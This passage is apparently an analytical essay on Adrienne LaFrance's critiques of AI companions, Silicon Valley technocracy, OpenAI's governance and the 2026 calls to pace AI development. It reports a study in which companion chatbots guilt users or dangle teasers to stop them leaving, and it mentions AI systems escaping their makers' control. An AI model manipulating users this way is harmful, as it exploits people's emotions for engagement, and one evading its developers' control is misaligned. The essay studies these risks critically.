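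She is harsher about chatbots. She writes that a conversation with an AI is "one-sided—an illusion of connection" and compares it to the Like button, which produces data rather than friendship. Her criticism combines a claim about what the machine is with a claim about what it does for people. Experiments can measure whether the conversation leaves people less lonely, but they cannot settle whether anyone is there on the other side.

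Companion chatbots reduce loneliness for a short time. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues found that a session with one relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Participants who used one every day for a week also felt less lonely after each session. The main reason was that they felt heard. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, until the recipients learned that the replies came from AI. LaFrance's disclosure rule would therefore take away some of the comfort.

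Longer trials of chatbots are less encouraging. Li, Folk and colleagues asked about 300 first-year students to text a supportive chatbot, text a randomly chosen fellow student, or write a short journal entry every day for two weeks. Texting another student reduced loneliness more than journaling did, but texting the chatbot did not. This supports LaFrance's view of AI better than her view of screens, since the students who benefited were talking to a stranger through a screen.

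Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran trials with 3,532 people, varying how strongly a model's responses encouraged a relationship with the user. After a month of conversations, they found no benefit to psychological or social health, although some users had become more attached. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI gave 981 people access to ChatGPT for four weeks, varying whether they typed or spoke and whether the topics were personal. Those who used it most each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonelier people may have talked to it more. The study also had no group without a chatbot.

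On this evidence, people really do feel immediate relief, so "illusion" is too strong a word for it, though it is about right for the hope that a chatbot can replace company. None of these trials lasted long enough to show the effects of years of use, and their results don't cover people who have nobody to text.

LaFrance gave a better argument in the podcast, where she worried less about the machines than about their owners. She said large companies would probably build AI companions and would want to profit from people's engagement and collect their data, as they had on the social web. She called such tools "not inherently bad" but said the incentives could become harmful.

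De Freitas and colleagues later found what LaFrance had feared. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), they examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular apps. In more than a third, the chatbot tried to keep the user talking, for instance by making the user feel guilty about leaving or hinting at something still to reveal. In follow-up experiments, these tactics made people stay much longer. One of the six apps, designed for wellbeing, did not use them, so companies can choose to leave them out. Reminding users that the companion is a machine will not solve this, because most already know.

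### Ideals and the race to build superintelligence

The main objection to LaFrance's programme is that norms cannot restrain companies racing to build superintelligence. Labelling every AI-written email and visiting friends every weekend does not affect what a laboratory trains next. A company that slows down out of principle may also lose to one that does not.

Companies can also adopt the word "humanist". Mustafa Suleyman (2025), in *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, applies it to the superintelligence he is building at Microsoft. The system would work on particular problems such as medical diagnosis and clean energy, which LaFrance would presumably welcome. But he also promises AI companions that "ease the mental load of daily life", a kind of product she has warned against, so sharing the word does not restrain either of them.

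In the same podcast episode, John Markoff compared AI researchers with the biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to debate the risks of recombinant DNA, after pausing some experiments with it. AI researchers met there in 2009, hoping to recreate that moment, but did not pause their work. Markoff said they wrung their hands "all the way to the bank". The biologists' caution lasted partly because the US government paid for much of their research and in 1976 made safety rules a condition of its grants, while no single funder has similar power over AI companies.

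Norms need someone with the power to enforce them, and LaFrance's best reply is that norms help create that power, because voters who regard a practice as normal will not ask a legislature to restrict it. The New Atlantis' *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), by an ethics council at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, similarly argues for judging AI lovers, sermons and lessons before people accept them. The laws on companion chatbots are the most useful precedent, though a mixed one. Legislators acted on a widely shared belief that software should not pass itself off as a friend, but the matter became urgent only after parents whose children had died by suicide filed lawsuits.

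A movement resembling the one LaFrance wanted has since appeared, though there is no evidence that her essay started it. Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the campaign group Pause AI. A press release from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, presented the declaration as a statement of the movement's goals (Hardin, 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*).

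That September, Curi (2026) reported in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* that the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, would appear at the same event. The congressman Greg Casar used the occasion to demand an end to the AI arms race, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). His demand goes further than LaFrance's proposals, which concern how people should live alongside AI. The breadth of the coalition is good evidence that an ideal can unite people who agree on little else, though it does not yet show that companies will comply.

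LaFrance accepts that superintelligence may arrive and treats it as a matter of culture and power. Her proposals on disclosure, human-only spaces and relationships do not address how to make such a system safe, so a society could adopt all of them and still build a machine it could not control.

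## The charge of authoritarian technocracy, 2024 to 2026

In the 2023 essay, LaFrance asked what people should value as machines improve. In *The Despots of Silicon Valley* (LaFrance, January 2024), she turned to the beliefs of the people who build them. She calls their ideology authoritarian technocracy. Technocracy is rule by technical experts in place of elected representatives, and she argues that these experts accept no limits on their power.

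### The argument

According to LaFrance, technology industry leaders tend to believe that all technological progress is good, that you should build something simply because you can, and that information should flow freely whatever its quality. They consider privacy archaic and look forward to machines becoming more intelligent than people. Above all, they think their own power should be unconstrained.

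They then impose these beliefs on everyone else through their products. A company that thinks privacy is outdated builds a service that collects everything, and its users live by that belief without having been consulted. LaFrance therefore calls the movement antidemocratic, even though its members often invoke reason and freedom. She argues that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google are now developing AI the way companies built the social web, racing to grow and maximise profit without transparency or caution. Given Facebook's record, she expects the damage to be many times greater.

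LaFrance links belief to conduct through a "philosophy of inevitability", the idea that if you can build something new, you must. She quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who told The Atlantic in 2023 that in a properly functioning world AGI would be a project of governments, but who went on building it. She also quotes Mark Zuckerberg, who once said that if Facebook had not created a huge social network, someone else would have. Both men are saying that a rival will build the thing if they don't, which is a claim about competition rather than a duty to build, and it may well be true. If it is, the problem is the competition more than any one executive's beliefs.

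LaFrance concedes that many people in Silicon Valley are trying to do good and that AI could cure many diseases. She also says that the main dangers of authoritarian technocracy "are not at this point political, at least not in the traditional sense", though she adds that a few people already have more or less authoritarian control over the rules of the digital world.

### Technocrats, futurists and Marc Andreessen

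Technocracy became a political movement after the First World War, when a small group of scientists and engineers in New York proposed putting a technical elite in charge. The public preferred Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. LaFrance sees a parallel in Italian futurism, whose artists and writers worshipped speed and action. Its leader, the poet F. T. Marinetti, published the *Manifesto of Futurism* in 1909 and co-wrote the *Fascist Manifesto* ten years later. She argues that a cultural movement built on grievance and the rejection of tradition can turn into a political one in a time of unrest, though she does not think futurism was bound to become fascism.

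Her modern example is Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that everything good depends on growth, which can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he concludes that technology is the only lasting source. He adapts a passage from Marinetti, replacing "poetry" with "technology", and lists Marinetti among more than 50 "patron saints". LaFrance calls the manifesto extremist but not fascist. In her reading, Andreessen starts from the reasonable view that technology has improved life and ends by treating any restraint on it as despicable.

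LaFrance is right that Andreessen opposes restraint. He writes that slowing AI down will cost lives, and that deaths it could have prevented are "a form of murder". He lists "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the names of a campaign to demoralise society. But she trims other passages unfairly. She reports that his enemies include "institutions" and "tradition", when he objects to "blind deference to tradition" and to once-vital institutions that have decayed. She also leaves out that his list of enemies includes authoritarianism, monopolies and regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to govern it.

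Andreessen looks much less like a technocrat with those passages restored. The interwar technocrats wanted engineers to plan the economy and abolish prices. Andreessen follows the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no planner could gather the knowledge scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. He thinks markets provide the discipline that power needs. LaFrance's best answer is that markets punish a company for failing its customers, but much less for harming anyone else. Andreessen has a stake in the question, having joined Facebook's board in 2008.

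Some readers admired the manifesto without reservation. James Pethokoukis, who writes about economic growth, said in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* that he had yet to find a word in it he disagreed with. The statistician Nate Silver agreed with 84 percent of its statements but objected to its dismissal of the risk that AI could cause a catastrophe.

Andreessen's strongest evidence is an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep about 2 percent of the value they create, leaving the rest to everyone else. If that is right, LaFrance underrates how much the public gains from the people she attacks. She also never weighs the lives that might be lost if AI is delayed, although she accepts that it could cure diseases. But the estimate is an average over many inventions and does not show that any particular one is safe. It also does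 not settle who should decide whether to take a risk on everyone's behalf.

### One manifesto and a whole industry

LaFrance calls the manifesto representative of Andreessen's fellow technocrats, but offers little proof. She notes that Donald Trump's share of the vote in Silicon Valley rose from 20 percent in 2016 to 23 percent in 2020. But more than three-quarters of voters still chose someone else in 2020, and the figures cover residents in general, few of whom run technology companies.

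Better evidence for the charge was available. The investor Peter Thiel wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. The blogger Curtis Yarvin wants to replace democracy with a chief executive with a monarch's powers. Chicago Booth's podcast *Is Silicon Valley Turning Fascist?* traces Yarvin's ideas through Thiel's circle to JD Vance, now the vice-president. In 2021 Vance cited Yarvin and said that if Trump returned to office, he should replace every civil servant with "our people" and defy the courts if they objected. The patron saints listed in Andreessen's manifesto include Nick Land, a philosopher hostile to democracy who supplied its phrase "techno-capital machine". But the list also includes Adam Smith and Andy Warhol, so it is poor evidence of a single creed.

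The Stanford professor Adrian Daub thinks only a faction of the tech world holds the creed. According to *Governing Without Accountability* (2026), an interview with him on the podcast Straight White American Jesus, a small class of billionaires including Andreessen, Musk and Thiel moved right in a backlash against the social pressures that followed the pandemic and the MeToo movement, but the wider tech world did not. If Daub is right, LaFrance attributed the views of a few very rich men to Silicon Valley as a whole.

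Altman does not fit her description well, because he looks more like an executive adapting to his audience than a believer in unconstrained power. In May 2023, eight months before the essay, he asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful AI. But Time magazine reported the next month that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act, and in 2025 Altman told senators that requiring official approval before release would be disastrous.

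"Authoritarian" is also a doubtful word for private power. In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that employers govern their workers because they give orders in which workers have little say. Chatbot companies don't give their users orders. LaFrance's charge does fit AI better than it fit Facebook, since someone who has never used ChatGPT can lose a job to it, and a system that escaped its makers' control could harm anyone. But printers and carmakers did not consult the public either, and LaFrance once thought it would be inhuman not to try to build driverless cars. AI differs in how much a few executives can decide and how hard their decisions may be to undo. "Unaccountable" describes their power accurately without implying that they rule by force.

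### OpenAI

OpenAI is LaFrance's main evidence that AI companies are repeating the social web's mistakes. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 because they believed AGI was too powerful and dangerous to develop from commercial motives alone. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm, in which Microsoft invested $1 billion and later many billions more. The nonprofit's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. He had his job back within five days. LaFrance allows that he may be the right person for the job, but concludes that scale and profit "won decisively over safety concerns and public accountability".

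LaFrance's account of Altman's firing relies on reports that the directors thought he was putting speed ahead of safety. The board had said only that he was not consistently candid with it. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for OpenAI, concluded that the directors had lost trust in him and had not acted out of concern about safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had an interest in that finding and published only a summary. Still, the finding leaves her version of the motive unproven. The public also did not lose any control it once had, because the decision to fire Altman belonged to four unelected directors who barely explained it.

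Her point about power is more convincing. The board had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive but could not enforce the decision against a large investor and employees with a financial stake in the company.

OpenAI's later restructuring fits both readings. In December 2024 the company proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business. Former employees and civic groups objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware examined the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. Under the arrangement completed that October, the nonprofit appoints the company's directors and holds about 26 percent of it, slightly less than Microsoft. LaFrance could point out that OpenAI removed its original cap on investors' returns and that nearly the same people sat on both boards. But two elected officials also helped make one of the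 most powerful AI companies change its plan, an ordinary and effective form of public accountability that counts against her argument.

### Regulation, universities and norms

LaFrance writes that for a long time she was closer to Andreessen on regulation. She thought the social web could still do more good than harm, and that values serving the public would win in the end. She changed her mind because she concluded that the industry's leaders would not act in the public interest. She now wants the law to protect children from the hazards of social media and to break up harmful monopolies and oligopolies.

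LaFrance still doubts that governments can regulate the social web without causing harm, and she distrusts the European model. Her example is the right to be forgotten, which lets people in the EU ask search engines to remove certain links about them. She thinks it conflicts with American press freedom and endangers the public's right to know.

None of these measures is specific to AI. In the essay, LaFrance predicts that AI will multiply the damage done by social media, but proposes no safety tests, licences or liability rules for the companies building it. She also blames AI companies for racing one another. Breaking up monopolies could make this worse, because more competitors would probably race harder, though each would have less power.

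LaFrance also wants universities to lead, because she thinks regulation cannot cure what she calls "cultural rot". She suggests that Harvard, Stanford and MIT could form a consortium to develop technology for the public good, since their endowments total about $110 billion. Universities usually spend around 5 percent of an endowment a year, which would be $5.5 billion, and donors have reserved much of that for other purposes. Microsoft alone had reportedly committed $13 billion to OpenAI by then. A consortium could do valuable research on that budget, but it could not keep up with the companies in building the largest models.

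Her remaining hope is that individuals will define ideals, as she urged in 2023. This time she names specific habits to question, including giving smartphones to adolescents and using YouTube in classrooms. Later events have supported this proposal. More than half of American states have since restricted phones in schools, and in December 2025 Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social platforms. Parents' unease became law within a few years, though there is no obvious equivalent for the training of AI models.

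### Rival diagnoses

Kara Swisher, who has reported on Silicon Valley since the 1990s, opens her memoir *Burn Book* (2024) with a simpler explanation, that it was capitalism after all. Noah's *How the Tech World Turned Evil* (2026) takes a view close to both Swisher's and LaFrance's, describing former idealists who became greedy monopolists and would sooner destroy democracy than let government restrain them. Greed explains why companies whose founders disagree about politics behave alike, but it explains Musk less well, since he paid $44 billion for Twitter and then drove away many of its advertisers.

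The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres blame a different set of beliefs, which they call TESCREAL. The acronym covers seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, which aims to enhance human beings with technology, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that followers use the threat of human extinction to justify expensive or harmful projects. Their argument helps explain why people who feared AI founded companies to build it, which LaFrance does not explain. But the label covers both Andreessen and the people he accuses of demoralising society with talk of existential risk.

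Other writers use the term "techno-fascism", which LaFrance avoids. The historian Janis Mimura, in *Planning for Empire* (2011), applied it to the technically minded bureaucrats who took power in Japan before the Second World War, and in early 2025 she saw a similar class entering the American government. Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Technofascism*, finds "striking resemblances" between historical fascism and the forms of control that have come with AI. LaFrance was wise to avoid the term. Mimura's usage requires technocrats to hold state power, which few did when LaFrance wrote. The resemblances Coeckelbergh finds are not enough to justify the term, because democracies also use surveillance and propaganda.

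The term "techno-authoritarianism", which appeared in LaFrance's online headline, has since acquired another meaning. The journalist Carole Cadwalladr, interviewed for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *How to Survive the "Broligarchy"*, uses it to mean the fusion of Trump's political project with Silicon Valley's technology. LaFrance had used it for technology leaders' own ideology, which they held regardless of who was president.

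### The alliance with Trump

Zuckerberg, Musk, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai all attended Trump's second inauguration on 20 January 2025. Musk had spent more than $250 million on the campaign, and for four months after the inauguration he led an effort to cut federal agencies and their staff, without having been elected or confirmed to office. His role is the best single piece of evidence for LaFrance's charge, and it meant that her remark that the main dangers were not yet political was out of date within a year.

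The alliance also counts against LaFrance's claim that Silicon Valley's influence "easily exceeds" Washington's, and she supplied some of the evidence herself that January. In *Capitulation Is Contagious*, LaFrance (2025) defends Ann Telnaes, a cartoonist who resigned from The Washington Post after it refused to print her drawing of Bezos, the paper's owner, and other magnates kneeling before Trump. LaFrance calls Bezos, Musk and Zuckerberg "new robber barons" and attributes the deference around Trump to conformity and self-preservation. She writes that Musk and Zuckerberg seem to care more about enriching themselves than about the public good, which is closer to Swisher's diagnosis than to her own of a year earlier. When Musk quarrelled with Trump in June 2025, the president threatened his government contracts. Needing a president's favour does constrain such men, but it is not the accountability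 LaFrance wants.

A speaker in WNYC Studios' *How Big Tech Sets the Agenda in Trump's America* sees little conviction in the alliance, only cynical executives following their business interests. The timing suggests this is true of some. Zuckerberg and Bezos courted Trump mostly once he had won or seemed likely to, as a pure opportunist would. Andreessen and Musk took more of a risk by endorsing him in July 2024, when he could still have lost.

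Andreessen's motives are mixed. He objected to President Biden's proposed tax on billionaires and to tighter regulation of cryptocurrency, in which his firm had invested heavily. In an interview with The Free Press, he made the reverse of LaFrance's accusation, saying that Americans had spent the past decade under "soft authoritarianism" and that Biden had tried to control AI.

In the spring of 2025, LaFrance moved further towards conventional politics. In *A Ticking Clock on American Freedom* (2025), she relays warnings from people who have lived under autocrats, chiefly the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, that Americans have little time to resist Trump. In the only passage on technology, she writes that its role in the rise of authoritarianism "cannot be overstated", because platforms that reward anger helped Trump win and now spread propaganda. The large experiments on Facebook and Instagram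 in 2020 give that claim little support. She does not mention AI, and she now describes a politician who benefits from the platforms, rather than their owners, as the authoritarian.

### The 2026 calls for limits

AI leaders made LaFrance's premise harder to defend in 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and Altman and Musk supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. A laboratory would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but people who think nobody should constrain them do not usually ask for this kind of government control over their main product. His plan would also give the public more control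 over AI than anything in LaFrance's essay.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal at the end of November. The Next Web reported that they wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. LaFrance could believe them and still object, because such an agreement would let a few executives keep making the decision for everyone else.

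David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The objection is somewhat persuasive for compulsory assessments and testing, which a rich company can afford more easily than a start-up. It is less persuasive for the waiting period, which would mainly affect the leading companies. Sacks's reply also complicates LaFrance's account, since a man from Silicon Valley with influence in the White House was resisting limits that the heads of the largest laboratories had requested.

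According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, by March 2026 Trump had accepted some regulatory measures on child safety and on the electricity costs of data centres, while trying to prevent the states from regulating AI. Public discontent before the midterm elections had led him to accept these measures, which suggests that voters had more influence over AI policy than LaFrance's essay implies.

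The strongest evidence against treating Silicon Valley as a single movement comes from its employees. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In 2021 LaFrance hoped Facebook's staff would find the courage to walk out. The signatories kept their jobs and went on building AI, as did the executives who called for limits, so her complaint about the race still stands, and their proposals will not be binding until a legislature acts.
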